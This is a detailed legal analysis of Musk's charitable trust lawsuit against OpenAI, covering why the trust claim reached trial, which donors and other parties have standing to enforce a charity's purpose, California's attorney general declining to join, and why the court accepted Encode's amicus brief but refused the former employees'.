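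An even chance that the donations had created a trust did not meet the ordinary standard for an injunction. The looser standard, which gives more weight to hardship, did not help Musk either, because the judge treated the other requirements as dependent on the trust. If a trust existed, protecting it would serve the public interest, and the balance of hardship would favour Musk because Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money, given through tax deductions, to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does irreparable harm. Without a trust, none of this supported his claim, so the hardship could not make up for doubts about whether one existed.

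In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets for about $97.4 billion. The judge remarked that the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

### Why the same question was fit for trial

In March 2025, when the burden was on Musk, the judge denied his motion because the evidence could support either side. In January 2026 the judge denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment for the same reason, because the burden was then on OpenAI as the party making the motion. At trial the burden would be on Musk again, so a juror who found the evidence as evenly balanced as the judge once had would have to decide against him.

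By then Musk had testified in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) that he had attached two fundamental terms to his gift: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was a genuine dispute over whether he had. In that passage she cited only the deposition as evidence for the terms, although elsewhere in the order she wrote that his claim to have attached conditions had "some factual support". OpenAI had argued that the same deposition proved he had attached no restriction, and called the testimony "dispositive". A judge may not settle such a disagreement on summary judgment, because it depends partly on whether the witness is believable.

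The different burdens explain only part of the ruling. The judge also held, in Musk's favour, that a term can create a trust even if it matches the charity's existing mission. If she had accepted OpenAI's view of the law, Musk's testimony might not have saved the claim, because both of his terms resemble language in the certificate.

The verdict was on timing and left open whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said afterwards that the evidence of a breach was "quite strong in our favor", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

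### Disagreement among lawyers

In October 2024, law professor Brian Quinn of Boston College told Fortune that "all those cases fail" when donors demand their money back or insist that a charity use it differently. Luís Calderón Gómez, a law professor at Cardozo, told the magazine that American law is "not very favorable" to donors who sue. Both were talking about donors in general, and Musk got further than their remarks would suggest, since his claim reached a jury. Aaron Hall, a practising attorney, argued in *Elon Musk vs ChatGPT*, published on his own website, that the doctrines of donor intent and charitable trust gave Musk a very strong case, though he admitted that he had seen only one document.

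The March 2025 order divided opinion further. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the judge to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School was more sceptical, Meyer reported in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (2025). She said that a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting without a binding contract, and compared Musk to a parent who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

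Kohli Tewari's test is stricter than trust law, which does not require the hospital's donor to have a contract. But she also asked whether Altman's reply in September 2017 gave Musk a valid claim or was only an "illusory promise", and this doubt is a real weakness in Musk's evidence. Grundfest's reading is fair if "might well" means at most an even chance. The judge's strongest remarks about the public interest all assumed that a trust existed, but she had not found that one did.

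Michael Dorff of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, and that OpenAI's was not. This argument rests on the purposes in OpenAI's own certificate, so it does not depend on Musk's donations and does little to help him as a donor. Dorff said the attorneys general of California and Delaware might still challenge the conversion.

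### Nonprofit and open source, but not safety

Musk has better evidence for the nonprofit term than for the open-source term. His emails of August and September 2017 are about nonprofit status, and in March 2025 it was the only condition he said they proved. None of the eight items, as the judge described them, mentions open source. The open-source term rests mainly on the certificate and Musk's testimony, with some support from his conduct. He told the court that he stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020 because he no longer trusted Altman after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, according to Courthouse News.

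Musk did not list safety as one of the terms in the deposition testimony that took the claim to trial, although the founders had agreed on its importance in 2015. In April 2016 he wrote that the wise course was to "approach the advent of AI with caution". When his lawyers sought the injunction, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission as a "safety-first charitable organization", a phrase OpenAI (2026) later quoted to the court. By the trial, Musk was describing the purpose of his gift as the safe development of AI on an open-source basis, according to Piedmont Exedra. Some of the trial evidence about his attitude to safety was unfavourable. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when challenged on the subject, KTVU reported.

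Even if Musk had proved the trust as he described it in his deposition, it would not have required OpenAI to test models before releasing them or to delay any that seemed dangerous. The nonprofit term might have improved safety indirectly, since a laboratory without investors has less reason to hurry, but the open-source term could have reduced it. In an April 2016 email, Musk recommended both caution and wide distribution of AI's power. These aims are compatible while models are weak, but a developer cannot take back a powerful model after publishing it, and others can remove its safeguards.

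The term Musk described in his deposition, as the judge reported it, allowed no exceptions to openness, although the certificate and his first complaint had both left room for them. Fortune reported that he was also asking the court to make OpenAI release the research behind GPT-4, which would have benefited his own AI company, xAI.

A court can adjust a charitable trust when circumstances change unexpectedly. Brody explained that under a doctrine called *cy pres*, judges traditionally try to modify the terms to match what the donor would have wanted had he known about the change. If Musk had established a strict open-source trust, OpenAI might have asked for permission to keep a dangerous model closed, and his email about caution would have been good evidence in its favour.

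## Who may sue to enforce a charity's purpose

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim in court. The law has traditionally given standing over charities to the attorney general and very few others. OpenAI argued that even if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, he had no standing to enforce it. Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Musk on this point twice, but her reasoning helps donors who attached terms to their gifts, not people concerned about how safely OpenAI builds AI.

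### Why attorneys general police charities

When a parent leaves money in trust for a child, the child can sue a trustee who misspends it. A charity usually has no such beneficiary, because it serves an unnamed and changing part of the public. Traynor (1964) explained in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the leading California decision, that these beneficiaries cannot enforce the trust themselves. Usually nobody else is willing to sue or able to represent the public in court, so the attorney general enforces the trust for them, a practice that goes back to the early common law. OpenAI is an extreme case, because its mission is meant to benefit all of humanity.

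The usual American rule also bars donors from suing. According to CALI, a donor can enforce a charitable trust only if the trust itself provides for it.

Ordinary members of the public cannot sue either, even when they allege serious misconduct. In the 1980s six San Francisco residents sued the trustees of the city's art museums, alleging that the trustees had parted with works for little or nothing and lent others long-term to socially prominent people. Scott (1987), in *Hardman v. Feinstein*, held that the residents could not sue because their only interest in the museums was the one they shared with every other taxpayer and member of the public. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Scott wrote that the limit protects trustees from vexatious and perhaps poorly investigated lawsuits by "a large, changing, and uncertain class of the public".

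### How California let others sue

*Holt* concerned a Los Angeles college that trained osteopaths, doctors who put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 a majority of its trustees voted to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided it "would not be detrimental to the public interest". He refused to let the three sue in the state's name and argued that only he could bring the case.

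The California Supreme Court disagreed. Traynor reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of misconduct inside a charity, and may be too busy to sue except over serious harm to the public. Trustees know what is going on, and they are too few to swamp a charity with lawsuits. The attorney general would still be a party to the case and could represent the public. One judge, McComb, dissented because he thought the legislature had given the power to the attorney general alone and could have changed the law if it wanted to.

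Traynor also called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect". A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. If OpenAI held assets on trust for a nonprofit laboratory, it could not defend a breach by showing that a commercial laboratory would benefit the public as much.

Traynor wrote in passing that donors who earmark their gifts for particular charitable purposes have an interest separate from the general public's. No donor was suing, so later courts did not have to follow the remark.

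In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel 2005), a California appeals court allowed a donor to sue. The donor had given $1 million for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery and complained that UCLA had appointed someone unqualified. UCLA answered that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce, and the trial court agreed. Vogel reversed, mainly because she found that the gift was a contract rather than a trust. Under the contract, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms, and the donor could sue to enforce it. As an alternative ground, she wrote that even if the gift had created a trust, the attorney general's power would not "in this type of case" have deprived the donor of standing.

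Only the alternative ground helps Musk. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes that part of the decision and says the foundation "moved to enforce the trust", which makes the case look like a closer precedent than it is.

### From the Second Restatement to the Third

Musk's best authority was the Third Restatement of Trusts, in which the American Law Institute reversed its position on whether donors may sue. Section 391 of the Second Restatement (1959) allowed suits by the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest, meaning a stake in the charity beyond that of the general public. It excluded "the settlor or his heirs", the settlor being the donor who created the trust. Section 94 of the Third Restatement (2012) includes the settlor among those who may sue. The Institute justified the change in its commentary by citing society's interest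 in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and better enforcing charitable trusts.

*Holt* posed a difficulty for Musk because it had adopted the Second Restatement. OpenAI argued that California courts had never accepted the Third's expansion of settlors' rights. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers replied that this argument "collapses upon a quick review of California case law". California appeals courts treat the Third Restatement as an update of the Second, and in 2022 one of them applied the updated provision on who may sue to a dispute within Narcotics Anonymous. California's Probate Code also adopts the common law of trusts as it develops. OpenAI had cited no case requiring the state to adopt the Restatement phrase by phrase.

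Her authorities show that California judges consult the Third Restatement, but are weaker evidence that those judges would accept its clause on settlors, which reverses the old rule. *Carne v. Worthington* (2016), which she quoted, held only that courts "may look to" the Third Restatement "for guidance". She cited no California Supreme Court decision applying section 94 to a donor.

### The rulings on Musk's standing

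Gonzalez Rogers first accepted Musk as a settlor in a footnote to her March 2025 order, "given the modern trend in that direction". In January 2026 she added that he had a special interest because, under the Third Restatement, every settlor has one, and because he had kept a right to advise on the money and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to it.

This ground was less independent than it seems. The Restatement cannot support it if California does not follow the Third Restatement on settlors. The right to advise is doubtful support too, because the Restatement's comment concerns a donor who reserves power to control or advise the trustee. OpenAI would be the trustee here, but the exhibits the judge cited concern Musk's power to advise the intermediaries that held his money. The only remaining support is the conditions on his donations, and the parties' main dispute was whether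 he had attached any.

OpenAI raised a separate constitutional objection based on the use of intermediaries. Under Article III of the US Constitution, a federal court may hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury of his own. OpenAI said Musk had no such injury, because he had given up title to and control over the money in exchange for an immediate tax deduction. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision. Philip Pinkert had put money in a donor-advised fund and complained that excessive fees were reducing the amount he could recommend for charities. The appeals court ruled that he had no standing, because he had not kept a right to advise on the money that paid the fees.

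Gonzalez Rogers found that OpenAI had read *Pinkert* too broadly. Pinkert had sued the organisation running his fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received his donations for breaking the terms of those donations. Musk had also used his right to advise when he recommended OpenAI, and neither side could identify a time when an intermediary had failed to pass on his money. The trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished *L.B. Research* because Pinkert had placed no restriction on his gift. Gonzalez Rogers applied the same reasoning to YC.org, the charity that accepted Musk's first donations on OpenAI's behalf. She wrote that a contrary ruling would greatly reduce enforcement of "a large swath of charitable trusts".

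The practical point is persuasive, since a donor should not lose the right to enforce a charity's promises by using a common method of giving. But Musk's payments into the funds were unconditional, and the funds' sponsors could legally ignore his advice. Gonzalez Rogers did not explain how a donor who no longer owns the money can attach terms to it when someone else gives it to the charity.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no standing under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, which governs suits over charitable trusts, partly because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs a company's internal relations. The judge held that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, based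 its headquarters and main activities, and allegedly broken its duties in California.

Musk still had to qualify under the California statute. The parallel provision for another class of nonprofits, reproduced in FindHOALaw's *Corporations Code Section 7142. Action for Breach of Charitable Trust*, shows how narrow these lists of eligible plaintiffs are. It covers the corporation (or a member suing in its name), officers, directors, the attorney general, relators, and anyone with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. A relator is a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name. Musk was no longer an insider, had kept no right to get his money back, and had given up his contract claim. The judge found that he qualified through his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", by which she presumably meant his unjust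 enrichment claim. This ruling looks vulnerable on appeal because a special interest is not on the list and a quasi-contractual interest only loosely fits "contractual".

None of these rulings binds another court, because a federal district judge's decision is not binding precedent, even for other judges in the same district. The California Supreme Court is the final authority on California trust law. If Musk appeals, the Ninth Circuit will have to decide whether he had Article III standing, even if OpenAI does not raise the issue.

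### Why the injunction failed

Many readers took the March 2025 order to mean that Musk was denied a preliminary injunction because he lacked standing. The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack publication about AI, reported that the judge "found Musk's standing uncertain" and had essentially written that the injunction would be justified if his standing were clear. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter that the lawsuit's chances on the merits were "definitely over 75%" if the court accepted Musk's standing.

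The court accepted that Musk had standing to bring the claim about OpenAI's conversion. The footnote that recognised him as a settlor also denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss that claim for lack of standing. Musk's own motion failed on the claim because the existence of a trust was a "toss-up", which is a question about the merits. Lack of standing did defeat other requests in that motion, which he brought with xAI and Shivon Zilis.

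| What the plaintiffs asked the court to stop | Standing | Why the request failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors | Musk had none, so the judge considered only xAI | xAI showed neither an unlawful agreement nor irreparable harm |
| Overlap between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft | None | The overlap had ended before the plaintiffs made the claim |
| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit enterprise | Musk had it as settlor | The existence of a trust was a toss-up |
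| OpenAI's dealings with businesses in which a defendant had a material financial interest | None | Musk and Zilis were not among the people the statute allows to sue |

The request about boards relied on a federal ban on the same person serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Both roles at OpenAI had ended before the plaintiffs added the claim in November 2024. A defendant usually cannot escape a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct after the suit begins, but the plaintiffs still needed a current or threatened injury when they filed. They had no evidence that either person would return.

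The request about financial interests came under section 5233 of the Corporations Code, which covers self-dealing. Self-dealing is a transaction in which one of a charity's directors has a material financial interest, unless one of the statute's exceptions applies. The attorney general may sue over it. The corporation, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer or a relator may also sue, but each must join the attorney general to the case. The statute does not list donors, so Musk's status as a settlor did not allow him to sue. He had stopped being a member in February 2018, and Zilis in March 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law" and dismissed the entire claim.

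That prevented Musk from pursuing a claim that directors had enriched themselves, which would not have depended on the terms of anyone's gift. He could continue only as a donor, enforcing whatever terms he could prove he had attached to his donations.

### The attorney general's refusal

Relator status would have given Musk and Zilis standing to sue over self-dealing. It would probably also have let them rely on the purposes in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation without proving that Musk's donations carried special terms. They applied for it, and when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not respond to their efforts to add him as a plaintiff, they named him as a defendant.

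On 14 April 2025, California Attorney General Bonta's office refused Musk's requests to sue Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI informed the court the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Supervising Deputy Attorney General Caitlin Noble wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She added that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought".

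Noble's objection had an obvious basis in the $97 billion bid that Musk's group had made two months earlier. According to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), Musk's lawyer replied that the attorney general had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. This explains why Musk could oppose a conversion and bid for the assets at the same time, but it only partly answers the objection, because he would still have been a competitor asking to represent the public while offering to buy the public's property.

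Musk's lawyers told the judge that the California attorney general's refusal to join his suit was "not yet final" and that they might challenge it in court (Harrison, *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit*, 2025). By June the attorney general's office had declined to reconsider. "There is no statutory basis for reconsideration", Noble wrote in a letter (quoted in MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

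Bonta declined to let Musk represent the public, but he did not find that OpenAI had kept to its purpose. He retained his own power over the restructuring and used it that October, when he and OpenAI agreed on conditions. The refusal also did not end Musk's charitable trust claim. The trustees in *Holt* had failed to get relator status too, and their suit went ahead because they had standing of their own.

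### Who else could sue

The same rules lead to very different results for other people who might want to hold OpenAI to its mission. The results in the table apply if a court follows Judge Gonzalez Rogers on donors and on applying California law.

| Person | Breach of charitable trust | Self-dealing |
|---|---|---|
| Major donor | Yes, if the gift was for a specific purpose | No |
| Small donor | Yes on the same condition, which few small gifts meet | No |
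| Current director of the OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes, with the attorney general joined |
| Former employee | No | No |
| ChatGPT user | No | No |
| Safety nonprofit | No, unless it made a restricted gift | No |

Anyone in the table could in theory become a relator, but only with the attorney general's permission.

For donors, the terms of the gift matter more than its size. Someone who gave $500 expressly for research on preventing AI accidents would have a better claim to be a settlor than someone who gave $50 million for whatever OpenAI thought best. But small donors rarely negotiate terms, and a judge might be less willing to let thousands of them sue. The exception in *Holt* was based partly on the small number of trustees.

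Current directors have the clearest right to sue. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation may sue over a breach of charitable trust and over self-dealing by other directors. Debra Turner had sued her fellow directors and then lost her seat. According to Justia's summary, the court ruled that she could continue because the statutes do not require a director to stay in office while the case goes on. Without that rule, a majority could end a lawsuit by removing the director who brought it. The rule does not protect a director who leaves before suing, so Zilis's four years on OpenAI's board did not help her.

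Former employees may know more about OpenAI's safety work than any donor, but employment gives them no interest in the charity's assets. In Musk's case, they could offer the court their views only as non-parties. A paying ChatGPT customer can sue if OpenAI breaks their service contract, but has no more standing to enforce the mission than the San Francisco museum-goers had in their case. The same is true of anyone who stands to benefit from safe AI or suffer from dangerous AI, because a mission meant to benefit everyone gives no one a special interest in it.

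A safety nonprofit's expertise and public purpose don't give it an interest in OpenAI's property, but it can still ask the attorney general to act. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, the petitioners cited the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators demanded that the full value of their charitable assets go to independent foundations. The petitioners wanted the same protection for OpenAI's assets. Commercial rivals can also lobby the attorney general. Meta, which develops its own AI models, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, The Markup (2025) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The attorney general can act on such requests or ignore them.

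### Whether more people should be able to sue

The main argument for wider standing is that attorneys general cannot watch every charity. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law article on private enforcement in California, argues that the attorney general's office has too many other duties and too few resources to make charitable gifts a priority. Michael Dorff of UCLA made a similar point about OpenAI, telling The Obsolete Newsletter that the attorney general's right to sue was nothing new. "What's unusual," he said, "is that the AG might actually do something about it." Private plaintiffs can also uncover evidence. Musk's lawsuit brought out Brockman's notes and led to three weeks of public testimony, although the attorney general had declined to join it.

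Opponents worry about the number of lawsuits and the motives behind them. Every suit takes money and attention away from a charity's work, and *A Charitable Catch-22* acknowledges the need to protect charities from harassment by "any minor donor". Suits by people who made restricted gifts raise little concern about numbers, because these donors are relatively few and easy to identify. Motive is the more serious problem in Musk's case, since he owned a competitor and stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money. But a selfish plaintiff can still be right about a breach, and involving the attorney general, as *Holt* required, gives the court a second view of what the charity needs.

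Letting more donors sue would do little for AI safety by itself, because a donor can enforce only the terms of their own gift. A philanthropist who wanted to hold a laboratory to a safety promise would do better to write it into the gift agreement, along with a requirement for yearly reports and a right to sue. In *L.B. Research*, the donor's signed agreement set out the terms of the gift and entitled the donor to yearly financial accounts and a short report on the work.

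## What former employees and safety groups asked the court to hear

In a federal trial court, a private group usually needs the judge's permission to file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, asked for permission in December 2024, and twelve former OpenAI employees asked in April 2025. Both opposed OpenAI's plan to take control of its business away from the nonprofit, and both relied on the Charter, whereas Musk relied mainly on the certificate of incorporation and his emails. The court accepted Encode's brief and refused the employees'.

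### Encode's argument about the public interest

Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), with the proposed brief attached, on 27 December, the day after OpenAI published its case for a new structure. Encode described itself as a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It supported only the part of Musk's injunction motion that would stop the conversion, and took no side on his antitrust and self-dealing claims. Musk consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

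A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction has to consider the public interest, so Encode could argue about AI safety without proving anything about Musk's donations. It began with evidence of public concern about AI. Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 Pew survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

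Encode then addressed the duties of OpenAI's directors, citing the Delaware rule that those who run a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". It took the rule from *Oberly v. Kirby*, which OpenAI later cited against Musk. In 2014, a Delaware court read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's directors owe duties to its beneficiaries, and Encode identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as humanity.

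By contrast, under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have a stake in the public benefit. Encode concluded that the restructuring would replace an organisation "bound by law to ensure the safety of advanced AI" with one that only had to weigh safety against profit.

This overstates the change in two ways. The certificate of incorporation required the directors to benefit the public, and a duty to ensure safety could only be inferred from that. Members of the public could not have sued the nonprofit's directors either. But the restructuring would have changed the goal the directors had to pursue, and the attorney general's power over charities would not automatically have covered the business once it moved to an ordinary company.

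Encode also listed safeguards it expected OpenAI to lose, including the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it instead. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally do that. The statute Encode quoted requires directors to balance profit and public benefit, which does not obviously forbid helping a rival, so the stronger objection is that investors would resist.

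Encode took the other safeguard from an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI itself had just published, in which Altman said the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode thought it obvious that the nonprofit's board would lose this power under the new plan. The message is weaker evidence of the power than the partnership's governing documents, which Encode did not cite on this point, but it shows that OpenAI's chief executive thought the power existed.

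Finally, Encode argued that control over the development of AGI is itself a charitable asset and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving it up. Encode relied on OpenAI's warning to investors that the role of money might be uncertain in a world with AGI. The charities' petition to the attorney general demanded full value, but Encode's argument would have ruled out a sale even at a fair price. Encode did not discuss what the nonprofit should do if it could not raise enough money to keep developing AI while staying in control.

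Encode told the court that OpenAI and its board had made "binding commitments to the public" on safety. It argued that the commitments were binding because the directors had a duty to the charitable mission, and said the Charter's promise about rivals reinforced that duty. It cited no case in which a court had enforced a published statement of principles like the Charter, and it did not say who could bring such a claim.

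Two prominent AI researchers supported the filing without signing it. In a press release from Encode (2024), Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize, said that letting OpenAI abandon its safety promises "when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the nonprofit board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk.

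### The former employees' account

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the former employees' motion on 11 April 2025. His clients, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked in AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

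The former employees first told the court that OpenAI's executives had repeatedly stressed to them that the nonprofit's oversight was crucial to OpenAI's strategy, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reports that they also recalled Altman's remarks at a company-wide meeting in late 2020. Altman had also told the US Senate in May 2023 that profits were capped and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

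The former employees said that OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and that some of them had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. They also said that the mission set out in the Charter had been central to their decisions to join.

The former employees concluded that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" by agreeing to give up its controlling role, as quoted in Ghaffary and Nayak's *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*. Like Encode, they cited the Charter's promise to help a rival that was ahead. Without nonprofit control, they wrote, OpenAI could no longer "credibly commit" to doing so, because shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

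The employees' argument is about who would keep the Charter's promises. None of the passages that the press quoted describes those promises as enforceable in court. According to Ghaffary and Nayak, it was Musk's lawyer who said that Altman had presented the mission "as binding". The employees' position is easier to defend, because a promise can be credible without being enforceable if the people in charge want to keep it and can overrule those who don't. But it makes safety depend on the nonprofit's board using its power, and the employees said less about what anyone could do if the board didn't.

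Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration about Altman. OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman at first denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later came to light, The Decoder reported. Markov called him "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", and inferred that he was probably also lying about his commitment to the Charter. Markov wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff while "providing no real check on OpenAI's growth".

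Markov's testimony does not fit well with the rest of the filing. If the Charter did not really constrain OpenAI while the nonprofit was in control, keeping the nonprofit in control would not be enough to make it do so. His account is closer to a claim of fraud, that OpenAI's leaders made promises they did not mean. It is weak evidence of fraud, though, because a false denial about exit agreements damages Altman's credibility but shows little about what he intended when OpenAI published the Charter in 2018.

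Markov worked for a competitor, which gave OpenAI a reason to question his motives. He told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same," the company said. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, and Musk's xAI were public benefit corporations too. The employees had objected to the nonprofit losing control, not to its closing, so the first part of this reply missed their point. The comparison with Anthropic is fairer as a comment on where some of them chose to work, but neither company had started as a charity with assets dedicated to a public purpose.

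OpenAI's better argument was that it had to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise funds from investors, and that the nonprofit would keep a stake whose growing value could pay for charitable work. Reuters reported that a $40 billion funding round depended on completing the change by the end of the year. The employees' argument about control is an adequate reply only if a laboratory with less money would still be influential enough to carry out the mission.

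### Why the court heard Encode and not the employees

Gonzalez Rogers denied the former employees' request to file a brief on 1 May 2025, in a footnote to her order on OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions to dismiss. The only reasons she gave were that the proposed brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she needed to resolve for those motions.

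She had been more receptive to Encode, granting its motion and one from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a forum post by a pseudonymous writer who is not a lawyer but linked to the court's orders. The difference puzzled people who followed the case for its bearing on AI safety, since both groups argued that the public would be better off if the nonprofit kept control.

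In comments on *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one explanation for the denial was that the employees had tried to get around the rules of evidence. They described meetings, memos and promises, which a court normally hears about from witnesses the other side can question. Encode had no inside knowledge and instead offered a perspective on the public interest. Another commenter objected that Encode had also relied on facts, such as opinion polls.

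The second explanation, timing, fits the judge's wording better. When Encode filed, the judge was about to decide on a preliminary injunction, which required her to consider evidence and the public interest. By the time the employees filed, she had refused the injunction and was considering motions to dismiss, which test only the complaint, so more facts could not help her. Lack of consent does not explain the different results, because OpenAI and Microsoft had also opposed Encode's request.

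The refusal was therefore narrow. The judge did not say that the employees were wrong, that their evidence was inadmissible at trial or that the Charter was irrelevant. In the same footnote, the judge also rejected OpenAI's request to take notice of "certain documents". The LessWrong post raised the possibility that these included the Charter, but they were papers from Musk's abandoned state lawsuit.

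Encode's success did not visibly affect the outcome. The March order refusing the injunction mentions neither Encode nor the Charter. The US District Court for the Northern District of California instead used the certificates of incorporation to identify OpenAI's charitable purposes. Its remarks about the public interest all depended on whether Musk's donations had created a trust, a question Encode had not addressed.

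### The objection from the Charter's date

The Charter appeared only after Musk had left the board and made most of his donations. The LessWrong post suggested that the Charter might have come too late to matter to any agreement with him, but that OpenAI's employees could have relied on it even if he had not.

This objection is strong against Musk's own claims. The Charter dates from 2018, so it cannot be a term of a bargain made in 2015 or show what a donor intended in 2016. Gonzalez Rogers applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's launch announcement when she dismissed Musk's false advertising claim. The rent Musk paid after April 2018 is a partial exception, since he could have read the Charter before paying it. But he would have had to show that he kept paying because of the Charter, and the Charter supports neither of the terms he claimed. In it, OpenAI does not promise to remain a nonprofit,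 and it expects to publish less over time.

The argument for considering the Charter is that it shows how OpenAI understood its own purpose, which would help a court interpret the promise in its certificate of incorporation to "benefit the public". Encode cited the Charter alongside OpenAI's statements to regulators. In August 2017, eight months before the Charter and while Musk was still on the board, OpenAI told California that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. In its federal tax return for 2022, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI also stated on its website that each director had to further a mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial".

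These statements make it hard to argue that safety was an afterthought or a slogan from one web page. The employees could have added that OpenAI's leaders explained the mission to staff the same way for years. All of this would support reading "benefit the public" to include some concern for safety.

The reply would not support everything in the Charter. Wanting to build safe AI in 2017 is very different from promising to stop competing with a rival, and OpenAI could say that the promise was a strategy its board had chosen and could change. The reply would also be more useful to a current director or an attorney general than to a donor, because directors and attorneys general do not need to show that anyone relied on the Charter before donating.

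### What a friend of the court can do

Trial judges have wide discretion over amicus briefs. Encode cited a 2020 case in which Gonzalez Rogers herself had let outsiders file, and another decision from the same district that said courts generally exercise "great liberality". In a 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War, another judge in the district granted all five requests to file and let anyone else file on the injunction motion without asking permission (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, 2026). Other judges are stricter. Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, complained in 1997 that most such briefs only repeat the arguments of the side they support, and called them an abuse.

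A good amicus brief can point the judge to law that the parties missed or explain how a ruling would affect people outside the case. Encode tried to do both. But an amicus cannot add a claim to the lawsuit, call or question witnesses at trial, or appeal.

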